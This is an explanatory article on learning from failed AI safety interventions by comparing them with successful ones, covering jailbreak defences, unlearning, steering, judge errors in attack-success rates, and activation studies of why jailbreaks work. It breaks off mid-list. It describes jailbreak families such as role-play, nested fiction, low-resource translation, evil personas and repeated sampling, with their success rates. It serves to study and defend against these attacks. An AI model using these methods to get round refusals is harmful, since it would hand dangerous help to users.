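# Learning from failed AI safety interventions by comparing them with successful ones

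## What is a failed safety intervention, and what does comparing it with a success add?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue whatever text it is given. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A model also learns things its developers don't want it to pass on, such as how to break into a computer or make a poison. Developers therefore use safety interventions, which are changes to a model or its surroundings meant to prevent harmful behaviour. Examples include refusal training, jailbreak defences, unlearning and steering. Each works in some cases and fails in others, and the pattern can look arbitrary from the outside. For example, a model may refuse a request and then answer it when the same words are sent again.

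A researcher who wants to know why an intervention failed can collect failures and look for what they share. This is a single-outcome study, as is a study of successes alone. A success-failure comparison looks for differences between cases where the intervention failed and comparable cases where it worked.

"Success" and "failure" here always describe the outcome for the intervention, although research on jailbreaks often uses them for the outcome for the attacker. The one exception is the fixed phrase "successful jailbreak", which means that the defence failed. The attack success rate likewise measures failures of the defence, as the share of harmful requests that end in a response judged harmful. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) point out in *EvalSafetyGap* that this rate depends not only on the model but also on what the attacker can do, how many attempts count, who or what labels the responses,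 and how the defence is set up.

### Four interventions

Refusal training is fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent each of 876 harmful requests 20 times to each of four small open models. Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, refused in 83.1% of its responses, as refusal training intends. The failures were mundane, such as a request for a copyrighted passage that drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones.

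A jailbreak is a harmful request that someone has reworded or disguised to get an answer from a model that refuses the plain version. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, list several kinds of defence: filters that detect or disrupt suspicious prompts before the model responds, separate guard models that screen inputs and outputs, and further fine-tuning of the model itself. One fine-tuning defence trains a model to respond to a disguised request as it would to the plain one. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), this defence cut the attack success rate on one set of harmful requests from 67.8% to 2.9%. A similar method, which trains the model's internal states to match instead of its answers, helped much less. Role-play provides an everyday example of failure. In *MLCommons Jailbreak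 Benchmark v1.0* (2026), prompts that used role-play or a ready-made template drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time on average, more than any other family of attacks.

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge or abilities from a model while keeping the rest. It often succeeds on the exact questions used in training. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) reports high error rates on those questions, as intended, but far fewer errors when the same claims were reworded. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) found that unlearning one simple fact in a small Llama model had about half the effect in languages with similar words and little effect in Russian or Portuguese. It also cites an older result in which a change to facts about "cheese" did not carry over to "fromage". Researchers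 call this kind of failure suppression, because the behaviour is hidden rather than removed, and further training or another context can bring it back. A relearning test, which briefly trains the model further to see how quickly the knowledge returns, helps to distinguish suppression from removal. Unlearning can also damage neighbouring knowledge that it should have spared. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) measures both this over-forgetting and under-forgetting.

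Steering adds a fixed direction, called a steering vector, to a model's internal numbers while it runs, without changing the trained model itself. The effect depends heavily on where the vector is added, and also on its strength. In a demonstration in Billa's *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), steering at a recommended point in the network redirected what two small models wrote, while steering at the middle, the usual choice, had no effect on either. Kumar and Ahuja warn that steering too weakly may change nothing and steering too strongly may produce nonsense.

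### Reading and changing activations

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which updates it using information from earlier tokens. The numbers at a given layer are called activations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) writes the activations at layer *l* as a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), where f⁽ˡ⁾ is the layer's computation, a⁽⁰⁾ is the input, and the last layer gives the output. A token's activations at a layer are also a point in a space with one dimension per number, so researchers can speak of directions in that space. A refusal direction is one that makes a model refuse when added and stop refusing when removed.

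The simplest tool for reading activations is a probe, a small classifier trained to recover some property from them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes became popular between about 2016 and 2019, when researchers used them to test whether a layer's activations contained properties such as sentence length or a word's grammatical category. A probe needs labelled examples, so it can find only properties that someone has already thought to look for.

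A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that is trained without labels. It splits an activation *x* into a long list of candidate features, *f* = φ(W_e x + b_e), and rebuilds the activation from them as x̂ = W_d f + b_d. The W's and b's are learned numbers, and φ is a simple nonlinear function. The network is trained to rebuild the activation accurately while keeping most of the features at or near zero. Each token therefore has a short list of active features, which people can try to interpret, for instance by reading the passages that activate a feature.

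Activation patching changes a model's activations to test how they affect its output. Suppose a model refuses a plain request but answers a disguised version of it. A researcher can copy some activations from the run where the model refused into the run where it answered. If the model now refuses, those activations matter to the outcome. Steering also changes activations, but it usually adds the same vector for every prompt, whereas patching uses values from another specific run.

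### Why this rather than that?

John Stuart Mill set out the reasoning behind a success-failure comparison in *A System of Logic* (1843). His method of agreement is to look for what several cases of an event have in common. His method of difference is to compare a case where the event happened with one where it did not, alike in every other respect, and look for what sets them apart. If circumstances A, B and C produce the effects a, b and c, while B and C alone produce only b and c, then A is the cause of a, or a necessary part of the cause.

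Mill saw that the method of agreement can mislead when an effect has more than one possible cause, which matters for studying failures. If the upbringings of two extremely selfish people had only one thing in common, it would be rash to call that thing the cause of their selfishness, because many different histories can make a person selfish. Jailbreaks may well be similar, since Kumar and Ahuja argue that different strategies can get past refusal by altering different concepts inside the model. A set of successful jailbreaks might then have no common cause, and anything the prompts share could be incidental.

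Suppose someone collects 100 prompts that got past a defence and finds that 90 of them ask the model to play a character. To tell whether such requests are more common among prompts that get past the defence, they also need to count them in 100 prompts that it stopped.

| | Role-play in 88% of successes | Role-play in 40% of successes |
|---|---|---|
| Failures with role-play | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
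| Successes with role-play | 88 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Share of role-play prompts that got through | 90 of 178 (51%) | 90 of 130 (69%) |
| Share of other prompts that got through | 10 of 22 (45%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |

In the left-hand column role-play explains almost nothing. Nearly everyone who tried the defence used it, and prompts without it got through about as often. In the right-hand column it is a real lead. The row of failures is identical in both, so no amount of staring at the failures would tell a researcher which column they were in. (The percentages in the last two rows depend on having collected equal numbers of failures and successes. If only one prompt in ten got through, the right-hand figures would be 20% and about 2%, and role-play would still stand out.)

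Looking only at failures can also make an important feature seem minor. If a feature appears in 30 of the 100 failures but only one of the 100 successes, the intervention failed on 30 of the 31 prompts with that feature. A search for features shared by all failures would have excluded it.

Role-play in the left-hand column can still be a cause of failure, just as oxygen is a cause of every house fire even though it is also present in every house that is not burning. The philosopher Peter Lipton addressed such cases in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990). He argued that many why-questions have the form "why this rather than that?", and that the "that" determines which causes count as an answer. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one has to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of the case where Q did not happen.

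Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than last. The Indian government's failure to store food may explain why it struck India rather than another country with the same drought. Both causes were present whichever question is asked. In a second example, Smith has paresis, a late effect of syphilis, and Jones does not. Smith's syphilis explains the difference only if Jones never had syphilis. If both men had it, it is still a cause of Smith's paresis, but it doesn't explain why Jones doesn't have paresis too.

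Jailbreaks written in code or odd characters make the same point. A model has to decipher such a prompt before it can comply. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* describes a threshold of ability below which a system misreads the prompt and gives a harmless reply for reasons unrelated to safety. So the ability to decipher the prompt helps to explain why a strong model gave a harmful answer when a weak one did not. It does nothing to explain why the strong model answered the coded request and refused the plain one, since it understood both. (The weak model's harmless reply also raises the question of whether it should count as a success at all.)

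Lipton argued that answering "why P rather than Q?" takes far less than answering "why P and not Q?", which requires a full explanation of P and another of Q's absence, seldom what the person wanted to know. He was replying to Dennis Temple, who argued in 1988 that the two questions are the same and the contrast adds nothing. Miller (2018) recounts the reply in a paper also called *Contrastive Explanation*. Lipton also gives a practical example. If a car is belching black smoke, a complete list of the smoke's causes is little help, because many of them also make the car run, and removing one could kill the engine. An explanation of why the car is smoking *rather than running normally* identifies the part that needs fixing. The same applies to a model that must stop answering disguised harmful requests without losing its ability to answer harmless ones.

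On this account, the contrast case rules out every feature the two cases share as an explanation of the difference between them, including features nobody has noticed. Lipton concedes that real cases seldom differ in only one way, and he leaves open what to say when several differences reinforce or counteract each other. Researchers who compare language models face this problem constantly, and its severity depends on what they choose to compare.

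### The unit of comparison

The unit of comparison is the thing that succeeds or fails. Six are common.

| Unit | A failure beside a success | Held fixed | Still free to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The model answers one wording and refuses another | The model; in matched pairs, also the underlying request | Wording, length, language |
| Sampled response | The model answers a prompt once and refuses it once | The model and the prompt | The random choice of tokens |
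| Fact | One fact comes back after unlearning, another stays gone | The model and the unlearning method | How familiar each fact was, how it is phrased |
| Layer | A steering vector does nothing at one layer and works at another | The model and the target behaviour | Depth, and often the vector, if researchers compute it afresh at each layer |
| Training run | A jailbreak gets through one run and not its twin | Data and training procedure | Starting weights, order of the data |
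| Model | One company's model answers, another's refuses | The prompts | Nearly everything else |

Sampled responses give the tightest control. A model normally picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much randomness there is. Larsen tested prompts under 20 settings, combining four temperatures with five random seeds, and between 18% and 28% of prompts changed label at least once, depending on the model. With temperature fixed at its highest value, 12% to 24% did. Even at temperature zero, where the model should always pick the likeliest token, 5% to 12% of prompts changed label, which Larsen attributes to rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistent labelling by the AI judge. If one prompt fails and another succeeds in a single trial, the difference may therefore be due only to chance.

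Studying facts individually can show variety that an average would hide. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) examines ordinary forgetting, in which new facts displace old ones, rather than deliberate unlearning, but its method also applies to unlearning. The researchers taught a model facts one at a time by repetition, then picked out those it could no longer give in answer to any test question. Plain statements of these facts still kept about 69% of the increase in log-probability (a measure of how likely the model finds a sentence) that the original training had given them.

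*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) found that the layers where steering works vary from concept to concept, so an experiment at one fixed layer can make the method look unreliable even when a strong intervention exists at another layer of the same model.

Comparisons between training runs are rarer, because each run is expensive. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took 25 recipes for pretraining data (pretraining is the first phase, before safety training) and pretrained three models on each, differing only in random seed. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order, which made 150 models. They measured how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. Two copies from the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts, with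 a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 between pretraining runs on the same data, and only slightly further, to 0.779, when the data differed too.

How often a model broke depended on the data more than on anything else, even though the data seemed to matter little for which prompts broke it. The recipe accounted for 49% of the variation between models in how often they broke, although with a wide margin of error (12% to 70%). As with the famine, the explanation depends on the contrast, even within the same set of models. Anyone who reports that "the training data" does or does not explain jailbreaks therefore has to say which contrast they mean.

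Comparing whole models is the least controlled comparison. Two companies' models differ in size, data, architecture and safety training at once, so it is hard to tell what caused a gap between them.

### Predicting a failure and causing one

In the right-hand column of the toy example, role-play appeared in 90% of failures and 40% of successes. Role-play therefore predicts failure, but it may not cause it. Role-play prompts tend to be long, and their length may be what weakens the defence. Length would then be a confounder, meaning something that differs between failures and successes and affects the outcome, but is not the cause under study. Researchers can test this by adding role-play to plain requests while keeping the length constant, and by padding plain requests to the length of role-play prompts without adding role-play.

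The same gap exists inside the model. Joshi and colleagues describe it using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of question, with refusal as their example. On the lowest rung, a researcher asks whether certain activations *h* go along with refusal *y*, in symbols whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). An accurate probe shows that refusal can be read from this layer, but not that the layer produces refusal, since an earlier layer could be causing both. On the middle rung, the researcher asks what happens to refusal when someone sets the activations to a chosen value, written p(y | do(h := h̃)). Steering, patching and ablation (deleting a feature) test this. A positive result shows that changing these activations changes refusal under the conditions tested, but there may be other routes to refusal, and a new jailbreak may use one of them.

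*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) shows that features a probe uses to read a model's activations may not affect the model's behaviour. The researchers split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, then ranked the features by how much a probe relied on them and by how sensitive the model's own output was to them. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's output far more often than deleting the same number of random ones. Deleting features that only the probe used changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour. Such features might still help warn of a coming failure, but changing them would not help prevent it.

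A good intervention changes only one thing, as Mill advised. For example, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) varies only α, the strength of its steering vector. The vector is the average activation for one group of responses minus the average for the rest, scaled to unit length and multiplied by α. The model always picks the most likely next token, so any difference between two outputs comes from α, not random sampling. A run with α set to zero checks that the set-up itself has not changed the responses.

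Questions on the top rung of the ladder concern a single case, such as what change inside the model would have made a particular successful jailbreak fail. Lipton thought that ideally we would compare a case with itself, Smith with paresis against the same Smith without it. Since that is impossible, we compare Smith with Jones, a different person who doesn't have paresis. Language models come closer to allowing the ideal comparison, because a researcher can run the same prompt through the same weights again, alter a few activations, and see whether the model now refuses. Joshi and colleagues caution that the result holds for that one pass through the model, and that applying it to other prompts requires further assumptions about how the model works.

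## How can a success be told from a failure?

Comparing successes with failures requires first deciding which responses are which. The person, rule or model that decides is called the judge. A rule might label every response that lacks a phrase like "I cannot" as harmful, while a model might follow a page of written instructions. Most studies use a rule or a model, because people are slow and expensive. All judges make mistakes, and those mistakes carry over into any comparison that uses their labels. If a judge tends to mistake rambling responses for harmful ones, rambling will seem more common among failures than it really is.

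### Two conditions for a fair comparison

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue that comparisons of attack success rates often fail to support the conclusions people draw from them. They begin with a hypothetical medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive, compared with 40% on the standard one. This difference doesn't show that the new treatment is better if the researchers counted survivors after two years in the first group and after three years in the second. The two percentages then estimate different things, and adding more patients would not help.

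An attack success rate is also an estimate of a probability, such as the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to a certain kind of request in a certain setting. The first condition, conceptual coherence, is that it makes sense to compare the two probabilities. The second, measurement validity, is that each measured rate accurately estimates its probability.

Using the same procedure everywhere does not guarantee validity. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of an intelligence test given in a language that only some of the children speak. Similarly, a judge that works well on one model's responses can work badly on another's.

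### One attempt or many

Their main example of incoherence is a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, a 2023 model from Meta. One attack scored 89% and the other 31%. The first drew eight responses to each request under each of 49 sampling settings, 392 in all, and counted as successful if any one was harmful. The second got only one response per request.

If each attempt at a request has an independent chance *p* of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

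| Chance per attempt | After 50 attempts | After 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 32.4% |
| 1% | 39.5% | 98.1% |
| 5% | 92.3% | over 99.9% |

A request that the model refuses 99 times out of 100 is almost certain to get through at least once in 392 attempts. The 89% and the 31% measure different things, as two-year and three-year survival rates do.

The original study concluded that certain sampling settings make a model more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 responses per request under each setting. The single-attempt rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the risk for many requests but raised it slightly above zero for others, and even a small risk can produce a harmful answer over many attempts. As an extreme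 example, suppose a model always answers 20 of 100 harmful requests and never answers the other 80. The rate is 20% after one attempt and still 20% after 49. If each request instead has a 20% chance of being answered on every attempt, the single-attempt rate is also 20%, but the model will answer practically all of them at least once in 49 attempts.

The high scores of sophisticated jailbreaks may partly reflect the number of attempts they were allowed. One large study compared 17 methods, allowing about 50 attempts for each, but gave the plain requests only one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, the judge rated at least one response harmful. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on that model, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges,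 so the figures are only roughly comparable, and such a high temperature tends to produce garbled text that a judge may score incorrectly. A method that needs 50 attempts should still have to beat 50 attempts at the plain request, though this result doesn't prove that clever prompts add nothing.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three small open models, and found that changing the number of attempts could reverse a ranking. On the model Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request scored 64% and one that uses nested fiction scored 32%. But the rewriting attack had up to 25 responses per request, and the fiction attack had one. When both had at most five, the fiction attack led by 66% to 16%. (The change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of attempts may not explain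 the whole reversal.)

Both ways of counting can be justified. *The Great Pretender* (2026) cites an argument that a rate over many attempts better reflects the practical risk. Similarly, *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that a developer who patches only the highest-scoring version of an attack may miss prompts that still get through with other versions. But the number of attempts affects which group a prompt falls into. If one set of prompts had 392 chances to fail and another had one, a comparison between them partly measures the difference in the number of attempts.

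### How a judge's errors change the measured rate

Suppose the two rates do measure the same thing, and only the judge is imperfect. Let α be the true share of responses that are harmful. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that it labels harmful, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it labels harmful.

Harmful responses make up a share α of the total, and the judge catches a fraction TPR of them, which contributes TPR·α to the measured rate. Harmless responses make up the remaining 1 − α, and the judge wrongly flags a fraction FPR of those. On average, then:

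measured rate = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

A perfect judge has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, so the expression reduces to α. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both produce harmful answers exactly half the time, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The table shows the result for 1,000 responses from each model.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
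| False positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Harmful responses flagged | 380 of 500 | 450 of 500 |
| Harmless responses flagged | 80 of 500 | 150 of 500 |
| Correct labels | 800 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 |
| Measured attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge makes 200 mistakes on each of two equally safe models. On model A, most of the mistakes are harmful answers it missed, so the measured rate of harmful answers is too low. On model B, most are false alarms, so the measured rate is too high. The two rates end up 14 points apart, and reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

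A researcher who knows both error rates can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate: α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). This gives 0.5 for both models, but it corrects only the rate. Of the 600 responses from model B that the judge labels failures, 150 are really successes, and the formula doesn't identify which. Anyone who searches those 600 for a common feature could find what makes the judge mislabel successes instead of what makes the model fail.

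Chouldechova and colleagues cite real cases in which judges made more errors on some models than on others. Two judges often mistook the distinctive safe responses of Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, for harmful ones, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In another set of results, a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order.

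Judges' error rates can also differ between attacks. A prompt padded with odd characters may confuse a model into producing nonsense, which some judges mistake for compliance. Repeated attempts make false positives more likely, because the judge can err on each one. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly count about 39.5% of requests as successful attacks after 50 attempts, even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

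They also sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. A keyword rule found at least one harmful response for every request. A trained classifier found one for 80% of requests, and a language model with detailed instructions found one for 50%. One of the researchers read the responses informally and put the figure at about 42%. Repetition alone does seem to elicit harmful responses to a good share of these requests, though to far fewer than the keyword rule flagged.

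*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used human labels to correct for false alarms. In one comparison, an attack that can make up to 10,000 attempts per request had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it.

### How much judges disagree

Nguyen and colleagues found the largest gap between judges for an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. They sent 50 requests to each of the three models, for a total of 150 cases. The keyword rule counted 144 as broken (96.0%), and the classifier counted 94 (62.7%). The language model judge, which had to check whether a response was specific and convincing, counted four (2.7%). The attack ranked first of eight under the first two judges and last under the third. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which involved no refusal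 phrase but didn't help with the request.

The classifier found no harmful responses to the nested-fiction attack, while the language model found 56 out of 150, so these judges are not simply stricter versions of the keyword rule. Nguyen and colleagues did not check their judges against independent human labels, so their results show how much the choice of judge matters, but not which judge was right.

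Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, had eight language-model judges label the same responses, under the same instructions, as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. On one set of 900 responses, the share labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%, depending on the judge. On a second set, Llama 3.1 8B never used the compliance label, whereas the reference judge used it 128 times. The two still agreed on 78% of responses, but the reference judge labelled 72% as refusals, so a judge that labelled every response a refusal would have agreed with it nearly as often.

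The small judges mostly labelled the compliant answers they missed as evasions. Their instructions help to explain this, because they described evasion as deflecting into fiction, role-play or disclaimers, for example, without giving harmful detail, and many jailbreaks deliberately wrap harmful answers in fiction. In the first set, the reference judge found 26 compliant answers to prompts with a fictional frame. Llama 3.1 8B recognised none of them, while a larger judge recognised all 26. Someone using the smaller judge to test whether fiction helps jailbreaks would have concluded that it doesn't, because the judge had counted all 26 compliant answers as successes.

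Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judging methods with human labels and got more encouraging results. On a set of 400 responses, the best method, which breaks each request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, agreed with people 92.3% of the time and wrongly flagged only 5.8% of harmless responses. A second set of 330 responses was harder because it contained no outright refusals. On that set, a method that asks a model for a single overall verdict was 85.5% accurate, but people judged more than a third of the responses it flagged to be harmless. Only 73 of the 330 responses were harmful, so a judge that flagged nothing would have been 78% accurate. Each set came from the developers of one of the methods under test, which could favour that method, although the question-splitting method came first on both.

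The HarmBench classifier, a version of Llama 2 trained to recognise harmful responses, served as a judge in several of these studies, with very different results. Mu put its accuracy at 88.3% on the first set. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) put it at 82.0% on a sample that deliberately included experiments with many doubtful labels. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, where guessing would score 50%, it scored 45% on responses by Llama 3.1 8B to plain harmful requests and 58% on responses by a larger Gemma model.

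Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* had people label only responses that another judge had flagged as harmful. That left out nearly all the plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and kept harmless responses that the judge had misclassified. The 45% is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on an ordinary mix of responses. But a study of failures collects flagged responses, so the low figure may be more relevant to it.

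*Confusion is the Final Barrier* suggests that the errors arise partly because judges tend to rely on toxic language when deciding whether a response is harmful. They could therefore count a menacing but useless answer as a safety failure, and a useful answer in dry technical prose as a success.

### Reading refusal from the first word

Experiments on a model's internals often look only at how the model's response is likely to begin. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) describes a common method, in which researchers list tokens that typically open a refusal, then add up the probabilities that the model gives them as the first token of its response. This takes a single pass through the model and gives a continuous number, which can show a change too small to alter the response.

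How well this works depends on the model. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) used the token "I" for Llama 3.1 8B, and either "I" or "As" for Qwen3 8B, which also refuses with "As a language model". The researchers checked these tokens against full responses to questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The large majority of refusals began with them, and almost none of the answers did. Llama's answers mostly began with words like "The" and "To".

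The check in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) was less reassuring. It scored each prompt by the probability that a smaller Llama model would open its reply with "I can't". This opening covered about 88% of refusals in a labelled set of 11,000 prompts, but in random pairs of one refused and one answered prompt, the refused prompt had the higher score only about 76% of the time.

A model that starts its answer with "I" can still either refuse or comply. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) examined ten refusals token by token and found that "sorry" was the third token and "cannot" or its equivalent was the seventh. A model that has agreed to play a character might well start with "I" too. A proxy that works on plain questions therefore needs to be checked again on jailbreak prompts, where the openings may be different.

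### "Harmful" requests that are harmless

Even a perfect judge can't make a test valid if its requests were never harmful. In the study of 17 methods, Llama 2 7B answered the plain requests on the first attempt 31% of the time, and Vicuna did so 52% of the time. In some categories the figure was above 80%. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were innocuous, such as one asking how adult content creators manage their online presence.

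They also compared the ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy they were supposed to violate. Answering would clearly violate the policy in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were clearly fine. Many asked whether the model *could* do something, so it could say yes without doing it. Llama 3 refused the one request that was a clear violation. A high attack success rate in that category is therefore weak evidence that refusal training had failed.

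Requests can also go out of date. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* found that newer models still answer some plain requests from a popular benchmark, possibly because current safety policies no longer cover them. A simple precaution is to keep only requests that the model refuses in their plain form, as Bin Safi did. This also lets researchers compare each successful jailbreak with a refused version of the same request. However, one refusal is weak evidence because the same model may answer on the next attempt.

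### What a trustworthy label needs

Labeling a result a success or a failure requires a written criterion, and criteria differ widely between studies. *JailMeter* (2026) lists several that other studies use, including whether a response breaks a particular company's policy and whether it is clear and harmful. *JailMeter* itself requires the response to satisfy the malicious request as fully as the model would satisfy a benign one.

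Suppose a model writes malicious code that doesn't run. The people who labelled responses for *A Coin Flip for Safety* would call it harmful, because their instructions were to judge willingness rather than technical accuracy. A criterion based on usefulness could call it harmless. The first makes more sense for studying whether refusal training worked, and the second for estimating danger. (Unlearning needs a different criterion again, since a model can stop giving an answer without losing the knowledge.)

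Small choices about how to classify replies also matter. When asked how to steal card data, a model sometimes explained how to protect it instead. Bin Safi first counted such replies as refusals and later as evasions, and that change alone raised one judge's measured share of non-refusals by 8.9 percentage points.

A study should report the judge's error rates separately for each model and each attack or defence, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend. To estimate those rates, people must label responses the judge passed as well as those it flagged, because any harmful answers it missed are among the ones it passed. Adding more judges does not replace human labelling, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. Judges also label the same response inconsistently. When Bin Safi's reference judge read the same 900 responses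 three times, its labels differed on 12.1% of them. This inconsistency adds to the randomness in the model's own responses, which affects how large a sample a comparison needs.

Finally, partial outcomes need their own label. For Larsen's copyrighted passage, the failure rate over 20 responses is 50% if the seven partial answers count as failures and 15% if they don't. Mu counted partial answers as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used a five-point scale from outright refusal to full compliance, and treated everything from partial compliance upwards as harmful. Both choices are reasonable, but a reader can't undo them from the final percentage alone. With separate counts, a researcher can run the comparison twice, counting partial answers first as failures and then as successes. If a supposed cause of failure shows up in only one of the two comparisons, that result depends on how the researcher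 classified partial answers.

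## Why do some jailbreak prompts succeed where others fail?

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), an early and influential paper, describes two ways safety training can fail. The first is competing objectives, where a prompt creates a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. The second is mismatched generalisation, where a request uses a form, such as an unusual encoding, that the model learned to read in pretraining but that safety training never covered. These ideas explain why jailbreaks are possible, but not why the same jailbreak wording works for one request and fails for another. Researchers have since studied models' activations to explain this difference.

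### A vector from one jailbreak that stops others

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, collected 352 harmful requests and 26 types of jailbreak, including role-play, instructions not to refuse, requests for a poem, and strings of nonsense found by automatic search. For each type that worked well enough, they computed a jailbreak vector. They ran a model on a request with the jailbreak wording and on the same request without it, and recorded the activations at a middle layer, at the last token of the instruction. The vector is the average difference over *N* = 282 such pairs:

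v = (1/*N*) Σ [a(request with jailbreak) − a(plain request)]

The pairs compare plain requests with their jailbreak versions, not failed jailbreaks with successful ones. The models refused nearly all the plain requests, but they also refused many of the jailbreak versions. The model Vicuna 13B answered only about 115 of the 352 requests when asked for a poem, so at least 167 of the 282 poem pairs must contain a jailbreak that failed. The vector captures how the poem wording changes the activations, whether or not the model then answers.

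The vectors for different jailbreaks point in similar directions. Their average cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, was between 0.49 and 0.66 in the four models that were easiest to jailbreak. Two control vectors were much less similar to the jailbreak vectors. One came from translating the requests into Italian, which did not jailbreak the models, and the other represented happiness.

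To test whether the shared direction matters, Ball and colleagues reran successful jailbreaks while subtracting a jailbreak vector from the activations at every token. They used vectors from the same type of jailbreak and from all the other types, as well as a random vector of the same length to check whether any disturbance would have the same effect. The table gives the percentage of these jailbreaks that still worked.

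| Model | Jailbreak vectors | Jailbreak vectors without the harmfulness part | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3 | 48.0 | 66.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1 | 29.6 | 61.3 |
| MPT 7B | 4.5 | 6.6 | 71.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 58.3 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5 | 35.4 | 85.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.1 | 35.4 | 57.2 |

The first column is strong evidence that one direction can stop many different jailbreaks. Even the vector from the nonsense strings stopped jailbreaks written in ordinary English. The Llama results come from only 37 to 50 prompts per model, because few jailbreaks worked on those models. Steering worked almost perfectly on Qwen, but it also lowered Qwen's score on a general knowledge test by 16 percentage points, so it may have been strong enough to disrupt much more than the jailbreak.

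The middle column shows the results of a test of what the shared direction represents. Ball and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction *h* by contrasting harmful questions with harmless ones that kept most of the same words. For most models, activations at the end of a successful jailbreak were clearly less similar to *h* than activations at the end of a plain harmful request, as if the jailbreak had made the request look less harmful. They then removed the component along *h* from each jailbreak vector *v*, leaving v − (v·h)h (with *h* scaled to length 1), and repeated the steering.

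Removing the harmfulness component from the vectors reduced their advantage over the random vector by about 40% to 73% on six of the seven models, but hardly at all on MPT. Lowering the harmfulness signal therefore seems to be a large part, but not all, of what these jailbreaks have in common on most models.

How much a jailbreak lowers the signal does not explain how well it works. Poems lowered the signal more than almost any other type of jailbreak, yet they were among the least successful in the main analysis. A prompt that gives Qwen an evil persona lowered the signal much less and succeeded 96% of the time.

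### Predicting which prompts will get through

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) asked whether a probe can predict which jailbreaks will work before the model responds. Testing this requires both refused and successful jailbreaks. They applied 35 methods to 300 harmful requests, producing 10,500 prompts. (Their total of 10,800 "jailbreak attempts" includes the 300 plain requests.) They ran the prompts on five open models and labelled the responses with the HarmBench classifier, whose accuracy varies considerably with the mix of responses. Depending on the model, between 5% and 36% of the prompts drew a harmful answer.

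The probes read the activations at the last token of the prompt, averaged over all layers. Kirch and colleagues trained them on equal numbers of successful and refused prompts, so guessing would score 50%. They compared three kinds of probe:

- a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations;
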